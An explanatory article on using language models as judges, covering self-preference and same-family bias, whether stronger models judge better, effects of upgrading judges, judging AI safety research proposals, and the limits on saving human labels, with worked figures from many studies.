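The two studies are compatible because they concern different tasks. Jeong and colleagues' result applies when one text breaks the instructions but looks impressive, which could become common if developers train their models to score well with a judge. The *MENLO* result applies to ordinary answers that differ in how natural or suitable they are. Choosing between two sensible frisbee sentences is closer to the *MENLO* task, while catching a polished sentence that lacks *throw* is closer to the one Jeong and colleagues studied.

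Jeong and colleagues also tried a combination, in which the judge analyzes each answer separately and then uses both analyses to compare the answers. On LLMBar, this raised GPT-4o-mini's pairwise accuracy from 68.0% to 78.1%, the same as scoring each answer separately. On MT-Bench, its accuracy fell from 67.2% to 64.1%, still better than the 61.7% from separate scoring. The method needs an extra request for each answer, but a developer can reuse the analysis whenever that answer is compared with a new one.

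## Preference for the judge's own writing

When a judge chooses its own text over another model's, it may be biased, or its text may be better. *Self-preference* refers only to the bias, which is a tendency to favour one's own text more than its quality justifies. Counting how often a judge chooses its own text can't distinguish this bias from a real difference in quality.

CommonGen-Lite has this problem because GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and one of the models being judged. In Ai2's results, GPT-4 Turbo had a win-tie rate of 50.78% (457 of 900 comparisons), against 50.44% (454 of 900) for the June 2023 GPT-4.

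A difference of three verdicts could easily be chance, but even a large difference would be hard to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo's sentences were slightly longer than the older model's and slightly less likely to contain all the words. A fair judge might have marked them down for that or found their scenes more natural. No second judge graded the same sentences, so we can't tell which from the table.

The table also can't show whether the judge prefers OpenAI's models in general. All three had win-tie rates close to 50%, while no other model reached 40%. That pattern would be expected if the judge favoured OpenAI's models, but also if OpenAI had the best models in January 2024.

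The earliest measurements were inconclusive. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that each model judge gave six chatbots with the win rates that people gave them. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. But the judges also favoured some other models, and the team concluded that they had too little data to establish a bias. They also saw no easy way to run a controlled experiment, because rewriting an answer in another model's style usually changes its quality.

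Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models' ability to recognise their own news summaries correlated with their preference for them. This suggested that judges might favour a text because they recognised it as their own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that such early tests didn't separate preference from quality, since a model that always writes better answers than a weak opponent should always vote for itself.

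### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Roytburg and colleagues start from three quantities, all for a judge that compares its own texts with an opponent's:

- The *self-preference score* is the average probability that the judge votes for its own text.
- The *true win rate* is the share of comparisons in which its own text really is better.
- The *bias* is the self-preference score minus the true win rate.

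The team decided which text was better by checking the answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions and by running tests on programs. For open-ended requests, it used the majority verdict of three other models. Those models agreed with each other only moderately (kappas of 0.60 to 0.68), so the "true" win rate is less certain for open-ended requests.

Let w be the true win rate, v the judge's average vote for its own text when that text is better, and u its average vote for its own text when that text is worse. Then:

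self-preference score = w × v + (1 − w) × u

bias = (1 − w) × u − w × (1 − v)

The first term of the bias is *unearned credit*, the votes the judge gives its own texts when they are worse than the other text. The second is *unrecognised merit*, the votes it withholds from its own texts when they are better.

Suppose the judge's own text is better in 60% of comparisons, and the judge picks it with probability 0.9 when it is better and 0.4 when it is worse. Its score is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, and its bias is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. The bias is 0.10 because the judge wrongly picks its own text in 16% of comparisons and wrongly rejects it in 6%.

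The bias also depends on how good the judge is as a writer. In this table, v is always 0.9 and u is always 0.4:

| True win rate | Self-preference score | Unearned credit | Unrecognised merit | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The judge treats its good and bad texts exactly the same way in all three rows, yet its bias ranges from 0.25 to zero. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on u, the votes for inferior texts. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) similarly distinguishes legitimate from harmful self-preference.

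However, u also has a weakness, because a judge that chose at random would vote for its own inferior text half the time, even if it had no preference for its own writing. Judges may come close to choosing at random on hard questions, and the questions a model answered badly are often the ones it finds hard.

### Substituting another model's text

To separate self-preference from ordinary mistakes, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's text with another model's:

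1. Take a question on which the judge's own text is worse than the opponent's.
2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own text, averaged over both orders.
3. Find a text by a third model that is also worse than the opponent's on the same question.
4. Have the judge compare this substitute with the opponent's text. If there are several substitutes, average the votes.
5. Subtract the vote for the substitute from the vote for the judge's own text.

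For example, the opponent might have written "The dog leapt to catch the frisbee that a girl threw" and the judge might have written "A dog throws a frisbee and his man catches it". If the judge gives its own sentence a 40% vote against the opponent's, and gives another model's equally silly sentence 40% too, it is a poor judge but shows no self-preference. If it gives the other model's sentence only 15%, authorship or something associated with it accounts for the 25-point difference.

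The team applied this to 16 models on nine datasets while reproducing four earlier studies. These are selected results, in percent. I calculated the votes for the substitute from the other two columns.

| Judge and task | Inferior texts | Vote for own text | Vote for substitute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, mathematics | 71 | 48.1 | 49.6 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 145 | 35.5 | 35.2 | +0.3 |
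| Llama 3.1 8B, open-ended requests | 2,038 | 39.1 | 32.3 | +6.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended requests | 324 | 43.5 | 20.6 | +22.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple choice | 58 | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN) | 59 | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 |

In mathematics, Qwen voted for wrong answers about half the time whether it or another model had written them, so its apparent self-preference disappears in this comparison. Llama 3.3 70B still shows self-preference, since it gave its own wrong answers 65% of the vote and other models' wrong answers 42%.

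The GPT-4 row, from the reproduction of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, shows a negative difference, the opposite of what self-preference would produce. But "equally inferior" means only that both summaries lost to the same opponent, here according to GPT-5. A substitute could lose narrowly and still be much better than GPT-4's summary, which would explain the negative difference without any bias by GPT-4 against its own writing.

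A similar doubt applies to the positive results. A model that answered C to a multiple-choice question presumably also judges C to be correct, so it should prefer its own answer to a substitute that chose D. Any judge that rated C correct would do the same. The team checked this by allowing only substitutes with the same wrong answer. Averaged over mathematics, programming and multiple choice, the difference for Qwen2.5 72B fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points, while for Qwen2.5 32B it barely changed (11.6 and 11.8). Agreement with the answer may therefore explain part of the effect for some judges, but not all of it.

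Within the Qwen2.5 family, the difference on multiple-choice questions grew steadily with model size, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B. Having the judge reason before its verdict had no consistent effect. With reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B's difference on multiple choice fell from 23.3 points to 9.7, but Qwen2.5 7B's difference in mathematics rose from 9.4 to 18.9.

Roytburg and colleagues describe their two main figures inconsistently. In the abstract, they report that 51% of earlier examples remain statistically significant and cover 89.6% of self-preference. In the introduction, they attribute 89.6% of self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, which is nearly the opposite.

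In the detailed results, 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and task (52%) remain significant, so the 51% must refer to combinations and not to individual examples. The 89.6% is what the control removes, as in the introduction. It is the average reduction when the vote for the substitute is subtracted, across the 50 combinations that don't involve news summaries. For Llama 3.1 8B on open-ended requests, for instance, 39.1 falls to 6.8, a reduction of 83%.

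That figure may understate self-preference. It counts every vote for a judge's own inferior text as apparent self-preference, including votes that would occur by chance. A judge that prefers the substitute also has a reduction of more than 100%, which offsets another judge's remaining preference in the average. In the 28 combinations that remain significant, judges gave their own inferior texts between 1 and 23 points more than the substitutes. The average difference was about ten points, which could easily decide a close contest.

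Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for quality by using only closely matched pairs of answers. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mark every answer out of ten and kept only pairs whose average marks differed by no more than 0.25. They compared how often each judge chose its own answer with a baseline that excluded its answers. Among 20 models, some that could reliably recognise a much better answer still strongly favoured their own. The method depends on the two markers, though, whose scores had a correlation of only 0.66.

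### The same text before different judges

Another way to remove differences in quality is to keep the text fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the team calculated:

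rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

First place is rank 1, so a positive number means that a model ranked its own answer higher than the other models did. The average was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers, including models whose answers the others ranked low.

The measured difference of 1.22 places slightly overstates how far each judge moves its own answer, because a judge that moves its answer up also pushes others down. If all eight judges were equally biased, each would have raised its own answer by about 1.07 places and lowered the other seven by about 0.15 places each.

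The preference persisted when the models had no list of grading criteria. It was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the models ranked conversations with simulated patients.

This design rules out the explanation that a model writes better answers, but a model could still favour its own work because it writes and judges by the same standard. If that standard requires a medical answer to list every possible side effect, the model will write such answers and rank them highly, whoever wrote them. The effect on a leaderboard would be the same, but hiding who wrote each answer would not prevent it.

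In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested judges on material that contained none of their own wording. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The models then graded all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The choices still differed by model. A simple program could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

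On average, Kimi K2.6 graded its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, but almost every other judge rated Kimi's selections highly too. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points, which is effectively zero. That figure excludes two judges that gave nearly all their grades in a narrow range, and including them raises it to 0.18 points.

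The result is evidence that taste alone doesn't explain the preference, because the selections reflected each model's taste but the judges didn't, on average, favour their own selections. Individual judges varied a good deal, however. The models had also chosen the sentences they considered most useful for a story, which isn't quite what the grading criteria measured.

In a second experiment, the team labelled each selection as either the judge's "own selection" or the work of another language model, and half of the labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 out of 7, compared with about 4.5 for those labelled as another model's. The true author made almost no difference to the grades, but all ten judges gave higher grades to selections labelled as their own.

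A judge can therefore favour a text just because the prompt attributes it to that judge. Yet when Ansari and colleagues revealed the models' names, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. A model may not always recognise its own name, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. Hiding authorship is still safer, since it has no drawback and removes a possible source of bias.

### Favouring the same family

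A developer who wants to avoid self-preference might use a different model from the same company as the judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether this is enough with four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Each family's judge, which never graded its own output, compared answers from every pair of families to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

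How much more support a judge gives its own family than the other three depends on the quality of that family's answers as well as on any bias in the judge. Support is the average share of a comparison that a candidate receives, with half a share for a tie or for opposite verdicts in the two orders. The team found a correlation of 0.95 between this difference in support and the quality of each family's answers.

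The better measure keeps the candidate's family fixed, as Ansari and colleagues did with each answer, and compares the support it gets from its own family's judge with support from the other judges. The last column gives the obvious measure, calculated from the published support figures. All figures are in percent or percentage points.

| Family | Support from own family's judge | Support from other judges | Family preference | Obvious measure |
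|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | −0.4 |

Rounding accounts for the small discrepancy in Llama's row. The Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families equally, although Qwen seems very biased and Yi seems fair if we look only at how much support each gave its own family. Qwen's judge gave Qwen high support partly because Qwen's answers were good, and the other judges agreed. Yi's judge gave its own family average support for answers that the other judges considered poor.

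The average family preference was 6.7 points. To check whether real differences in quality were responsible, two people compared some of the same answers without knowing their source. Adding their verdicts to the analysis did not reduce the preference. But they agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs and could have missed small differences in quality.

Familiar wording may partly explain this preference. Language models assign a probability to each piece of text, and the judges gave text from their own family about twice the probability per word or word fragment that they gave text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this in their regression, the family effect shrank by 61%. They caution that this doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since good writing may also be easier to predict. But a preference for familiar wording would fit Chae and colleagues' finding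 that self-preference disappeared once the judges had no wording of their own to grade.

The judges were unreliable. They reversed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs when the order of the two texts changed, and Gemma's judge did so on 78.8%. Each reversal counts as half a win for both sides, so it hides any family preference on that pair. The preference was 21.1 points among pairs with consistent verdicts, but Qwen's judge contributed many more of those pairs than Gemma's, so this isn't a corrected estimate for all four judges. Leaving out Qwen's judge also reduced the overall preference from 6.7 to 3.7 points.

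Other studies have found little or no such preference. Zarei and colleagues used GPT-oss 120B as one of their summary writers and one of their judges. After they equalised the summaries' lengths, it favoured its own summaries no more than the other judges did. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge's support for Qwen's feedback was 2.78 points lower than that of the other judges.

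*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 showed no consistent preference for their own work when they graded explanations of how parts of a neural network work. For the quality of the descriptions, Gemini gave higher scores than GPT-5.4 did, even to GPT-5.4's own work. On a second measure, based on accuracy, each judge scored its own family slightly higher than the other judge did. GPT-5.4's family received 0.73 from GPT-5.4 and 0.67 from Gemini, while Gemini's family received 0.90 from Gemini and 0.85 from GPT-5.4. Two judges are too few to show whether this is a pattern.

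Family preference therefore seems common but not universal, and it is probably smaller than the gap between a strong model and a weak one. It matters more at the top of a leaderboard, where scores are close. Awuni and colleagues' average of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in a recent AlpacaEval top ten, though the two scales aren't directly comparable. A judge from a family with no model being compared avoids the problem, and a panel of judges from several families can reduce it.

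### The dictionary test

The largest reported self-preference, 73.3 percentage points, comes from *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026). They took definitions from five established English dictionaries and four language models, and had the same four models judge them in 8,000 blind comparisons. The judges also chose whichever definition came first 65.7% of the time, and their agreement was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.357.

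Dictionary definitions are a good test in some ways because they are short, have a clear purpose, and can be compared with versions written by professional editors. A blind comparison hides the author's name, but the definitions may still differ in quality, and the study's abstract mentions no control for this.

How much this matters depends on what the 73.3 points are measured against. Suppose a model chose its own definitions 90% of the time, and the rate it was compared with was 16.7%. If 16.7% was how often the other three judges chose those same definitions, better writing couldn't explain the gap, because the definitions were identical. If it was how often the model chose other models' definitions, its own might have been much better. The two measures of family preference differ in the same way, and one of them made Qwen look twice as biased as it was.

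The figure is also the highest among four judges, so it is weak evidence about a typical judge. It is far above 23 points, the largest difference in Roytburg and colleagues' controlled results, which is a reason to suspect that quality or some other difference between the definitions contributed. Comparing each model's win rate under its own judgment with its win rate under the other three would remove that doubt, and would need no new judgments if all four judges saw the same pairs.

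## Whether a stronger model is a better judge

Someone who rules out judges related to the candidates still has to choose among the remaining models, and the usual choice is the strongest one they can afford. "Stronger" can mean three different things:

- *General ability*: the model scores higher on broad tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.
- *Task ability*: the model is better at the task being judged, such as writing natural sentences about dogs and frisbees.
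- *Discrimination*: the model is better at telling good work from bad.

A judge must be able to tell better text from worse. General ability and skill at the task help only if they improve that ability, and they may not. On CommonGen-Lite, GPT-3.5's sentences did almost as well against human ones as GPT-4's did. But in tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 was less likely than GPT-3.5 to change its verdict when two similar answers swapped places. The tasks were different, so this is only a hint that two models can write about equally well but differ in how well they judge.

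### Whether judging is easier than writing

The case for using a strong writer as a judge goes roughly like this:

1. Recognising good work takes no more ability than producing it.
2. A model that writes better than the candidates can therefore judge them.
3. The model uses that ability when it judges.
4. The work it recognises as good is the work the user wants.

For many tasks, checking an answer is easier than producing one. Finding two factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 is 8,633. It is also easier to see that a sentence contains *dog*, *frisbee*, *catch* and *throw* than to write a good sentence with those words. For other tasks, checking is no easier. To find out whether a column of figures adds up to 280 or 295, a judge has to add it up, which is the original task. Judging a research proposal may be harder than writing one, because the judge has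 to predict how the research would turn out.

Step 2 depends on step 1, so it is safest where checking is easier. Step 3 can fail even when the first two hold. In 2023, GPT-4 accepted a wrong total for a customer's books, although it found the right one when it saw the question alone. Zheng and colleagues tested how common this was with ten mathematics questions, each answered by two weak chatbots. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, for 20 judgments in total. The team counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

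| What GPT-4 had to do | Failures in 20 |
|---|---|
| Compare the answers with the ordinary prompt | 14 |
| Solve the problem first, with the answers in view | 6 |
| Compare the answers with a solution it had written earlier, without seeing them | 3 |

When GPT-4 could see the chatbots' answers while solving the problem, it often repeated their mistakes. Writing the solution before seeing the answers removed that influence, and the judge then only had to compare two results. GPT-4 had the same knowledge in all three rows, so the failures in the first row came mostly from not using it. Ten questions are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but a drop from 14 failures to 3 is unlikely to be due to chance.

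If a judge writes its own reference and gets the solution wrong, it will probably reject correct answers that differ from that reference. On a yes-or-no question, a judge that only compares the candidate's answer with its own will judge correctly exactly as often as it answers correctly. How well the judge can tell good answers from bad therefore depends on how well it can do the task, so the method is an improvement only if the judge is good at the task. The method also works much better for questions with one right answer than for frisbee sentences, because a good sentence need not resemble the reference.

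The 2023 failure rate is not a reliable guide to current models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 22 as expired and 17 as weakened. Many of the expired claims concerned failures of ability, such as miscounting letters. Claims about judging lasted no better overall, and only three of ten persisted or grew stronger. One of the claims that grew stronger was that judges prefer their own texts. Better models seem to make fewer mistakes, but they may still have the same biases.

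### Correct answers and preferred answers

The best evidence that stronger models are better judges comes from JudgeBench, where each label records which of two answers is correct. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on its 350 pairs in 2026. Kappa ranged from 0.271 for Mixtral 8x22B (released April 2024) to 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6 (released February 2026). Mixtral picked the correct answer 65.6% of the time and Claude 95.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

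On MT-Bench, where the labels are people's votes, the same judges all lay between 0.376 and 0.511. These are some of them, with their rank among the 21 in brackets:

| Judge | Released | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) |
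| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) |
| GPT-oss 120B | August 2025 | 0.441 (12) | 0.687 (6) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | March 2026 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 0.392 (20) | 0.271 (21) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 0.376 (21) | 0.372 (16) |

Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places between the two benchmarks, and MiniMax M2.7 rose 12. Across all 21 judges, the two rankings correlate at about 0.50, so a judge's place on one benchmark is at best a rough guide to its place on the other.

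Llama was clearly near the bottom on JudgeBench, but its fall from fifth place on MT-Bench is less dramatic than it sounds, because fifth place meant so little. With 2,391 pairs, a kappa of this size has a margin of error of about 0.03, and every judge from second place to fifteenth was within 0.03 of Llama. The judges all saw the same pairs, so the differences between them are somewhat more certain than that margin suggests, but fifth place was still hard to distinguish from the places around it.

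The kind of label explains much of the difference. The correct answer to a mathematics problem doesn't depend on who grades it, so a judge that solves every problem can match every label. When the labels are people's votes, disagreement among voters limits how often a judge can match them. If voters split 70 to 30 over which of two chat replies is better, no judge can expect to match a randomly chosen voter more than 70% of the time, however capable it is.

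MT-Bench's narrow range could therefore mean that a better judge can't score higher against its labels, or that stronger models are no better at predicting taste. The limit set by the labels probably explains much of it. Two people agree on MT-Bench with a kappa of roughly 0.45 when ties count, which is in the middle of the model judges' range. Comparing the judges with a pooled human vote would be fairer, and might show more room for them to improve.

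Newer judges show the same split on other preference data. These are results from Cao and colleagues, in percent, before the team made any adjustment to the judges:

| Judge | JudgeBench (correctness) | Arena-Expert (preference) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.5 | 59.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 90.9 | 63.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.3 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 56.5 | 50.6 |

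The top three judges rank in opposite order on the two tests. The distilled DeepSeek model was 33 points behind Kimi K3 at recognising correct answers but two points ahead at predicting preferences. Some of this may be noise, because the JudgeBench percentages are consistent with a test of only 77 pairs, which would make Kimi K3's lead over Gemma there four pairs. But the smallest model was poor at both tasks, which suggests that predicting preferences requires a minimum level of ability, beyond which more ability helps less.

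Even for correctness, a model's general ability is an imperfect guide to how well it judges. GPT-5.4 was the newest large OpenAI model in the 2026 study, but it had a lower kappa on JudgeBench than OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, which was seven months older and cost about a seventeenth as much per word of input.

Step 4 of the argument therefore holds better for some tasks than for others. Someone checking whether a hockey summary gives the right score has good reason to choose a judge that does well on JudgeBench. But doing well on JudgeBench is weak evidence that a judge can tell which of two sensible frisbee sentences sounds more natural. Comparing judges with a small set of human votes on such sentences would be a better way to choose one for that task.

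### Upgrading the judge

Developers often replace a judge when a new version comes out. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) tested whether this improves the judging. It compared judges across four sizes of Qwen3, with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and across four successive releases of MiniMax M2, from M2 to M2.7.

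Three of the four tests consisted of pairs of answers: 419 from LLMBar (the test with attractive wrong answers), 1,997 from Chatbot Arena, and 894 from PandaLM (a collection of human judgments on a broad range of tasks). In the fourth, the judges gave each of 200 answers to technical questions one of three grades.

| Test | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
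| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | MiMo-V2-Pro, 74.2% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax M2.7, 85.7% |
| Technical answers | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

A model nineteen times as large was much better on the deceptive pairs and somewhat better on Arena votes, but no better on PandaLM or the technical answers. It had room to improve on PandaLM, since another judge scored almost nine points higher on the same pairs.

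Most of the gain on LLMBar came from the first step. The 1.7B model scored slightly below chance, so the attractive wrong answers were misleading it, while the 4B model reached 61.7%. The team compared each judge with the next one up on all three sets of pairs, counting only the pairs that one judge got right and the other wrong. After correction for running 18 tests, only the step from 1.7B to 4B was statistically significant, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. No step between MiniMax releases was significant even without the correction, and none changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points.

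The MiniMax upgrades may still have helped. The study could easily have missed a two-point improvement between releases, and several of those in a row would add up. If two releases gave different verdicts on 10% of the LLMBar pairs, or 42 of them, the newer one would have to be right on at least 28 to pass an uncorrected significance test, which is a gain of 3.3 points.

The larger and newer judges were also less affected by the order of the answers. On LLMBar, Qwen3 1.7B reversed its verdict on 32.0% of pairs when the two answers swapped places, while the MiniMax releases did so on 11.7% to 14.7%, with the newest, M2.7, at the top of that range. Adding harmless padding to an answer also had much less effect on the MiniMax judges. Across the eight models, the better judges were less biased, but the models came from only two families, so some other difference between Qwen3 and MiniMax could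 explain the pattern.

A newer model can also judge better than a much larger one. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open model, compared judges for choosing between answers during training. The existing judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, required four computing nodes, while the two newer Qwen models tested each fit on one. On JudgeBench, Qwen3.6 27B scored 84.0% and Qwen3.5 35B scored 79.1%, against the large model's 77.5%. But Qwen3.5 35B scored more than ten points below the large model on RewardBench 2, mostly because it did badly on the part that tests how a judge handles several equally good answers.

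Average scores can hide such differences. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3.6 27B scored 76.5% and the old judge 76.1%. Without the section on equally good answers, Qwen would trail by 74.4% to 76.1%, because it was worse at judging whether answers were accurate, on topic and safe. All three judges scored below 46% at judging whether answers followed precise instructions. A requirement to include certain words is such an instruction, so even a good modern judge may be a poor substitute for a program that counts them.

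Developers can also train a model specifically to judge. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu et al., 2026) says that people often prefer such judges to larger general models because the trained judges perform better for their size and are less prone to common biases. If so, a model can get better at telling better answers from worse ones without a matching improvement in general ability. The paper also questions whether the usual tests of these judges are realistic, since a judge trained on the answers of today's models will soon have to grade answers from newer models.

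Replacing a judge with a better one makes it harder to track a system's progress. If a system's win rate rises from 52% to 56% in the month the judge changes, the system may be no better than before. Regrading the old outputs with the new judge would show whether the system had improved.

### Choosing between research proposals

Much of the work people most want a judge to assess has no checkable answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. This is a hard case for the argument that judging is easier than writing, because a language model wrote all the proposals and no experiment had yet shown which were worth pursuing.

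The team built the test in several steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about AI safety.
2. Four researchers, from a group of ten, scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. The team kept pairs of proposals to which one researcher, with strong confidence, had given scores at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs.

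This left 92 pairs. Of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the researchers' labels on 60% of them, while the worst matched about 41%. The team estimated that other experienced researchers would match 77%.

The test is too small to rank the models. Guessing on 92 pairs gives a score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, and if 19 models all guessed independently, the best would be expected to score about 60%. Some proposals also appear in up to ten pairs, so the 92 results contain less information than 92 independent ones would. A score of 60% is therefore little evidence of ability by itself, and a score slightly below 50% is no evidence that a model judges worse than chance. Fable 5 may still have some real ability, since its score rose from 48% to 60% as it was allowed to reason for longer, and it rose by the same amount when it scored each proposal alone.

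Noise in the labels lowers every score, including a perfect judge's. Suppose each pair has a truly better proposal, and the labels and the other researchers' choices are equally accurate and err independently. If each is right with probability r, they agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². Setting this to 0.77 gives r = 0.87, so a perfect judge would match about 87% of the labels. A judge that matched 60% would be right about 64% of the time. On these assumptions, correcting for label noise raises the judge's score by a few points but still leaves it below people's.

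The human figure needs more caution. It rests on 85 pairs, and for many of these the team had to combine scores from two researchers who had each read only one proposal. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. Unlike the models, the researchers had also discussed the proposals. Before discussion, with all levels of confidence included, they agreed only 53% of the time. In the comments on a blog post about *TASTE*, one of the team accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

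Some of the models' errors seemed to come from applying the wrong standard rather than from guessing. The researchers and the models were both told to disregard how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models often judged by that anyway, especially when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score comes from the same setting, it matched only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points, or about three pairs.

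Conversely, a model can outdo experts at planning experiments even though no model is clearly good at choosing between proposals. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems, with a separate program writing the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with 2.3 times less computing (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison between planning and judging is imperfect because the models were different and the tasks gave them different information. A model designing experiments learns from each result, while a judge of proposals has only the text and must predict other people's opinions. Judging may be harder because it lacks this feedback.

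### How many human labels a judge can save

At the frontier, the newest model may be better than any available judge. Evaluators can have people label some of the answers, use those labels to estimate the judge's errors, and correct its verdicts on the rest. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades.

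A simplified version of the argument shows where the half comes from. It makes these assumptions:

- Every answer is either right or wrong, and the aim is to estimate the share p that are right, without bias.
- People label a random sample of the answers, and their labels are correct.
- The judge can grade any number of answers for free, but it says only "right" or "wrong".
- The share of the judge's verdicts that are correct is no higher than p.
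- Answers that the judge calls right are right more often than the others.

The last assumption excludes a judge so reliably mistaken that one could simply reverse its verdicts.

The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance that remains to be estimated from them. Without a judge, this variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that are right. With a judge, the developer knows how many answers the judge calls right and how many it calls wrong, so only the variance within each of those two groups remains.

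Suppose the model gets 90% of its answers right and the judge gets 90% of its verdicts right. The judge is most useful if its only errors are calling right answers wrong. It then calls 80% of the answers right, all of them correctly, so that group has no variance. It calls the other 20% wrong, but only half of them are, so the variance within that group is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which contributes 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 to the total. Without the judge, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The developer therefore still needs 0.05 / 0.09 = 56% of the labels, or 556 instead of 1,000.

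For any p above one half, the same calculation gives:

smallest share of labels still needed = 1 / (2p)

Since the model's accuracy p can't exceed 1, the share of labels still needed can't fall below one half. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the share is 83%. If the judge instead errs by passing every wrong answer, it marks every answer as right and saves no labels.

The condition on the judge's accuracy is stricter than it may seem, because a program that marks every answer right has the same accuracy, p, as the model being judged. When the model is right 95% of the time, a judge that is right 94% of the time is less accurate than that program, although it may still save some labels because it makes errors on different answers.

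A judge that is much better than the model it grades can save far more labels. If the model is right 60% of the time and the judge 95%, the developer needs only about a fifth of the labels. Judges were much stronger than the models they graded in 2023, when GPT-4 graded small chatbots, but a laboratory testing its newest model has a judge weaker than the model. Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings in their experiments than the limit allows.

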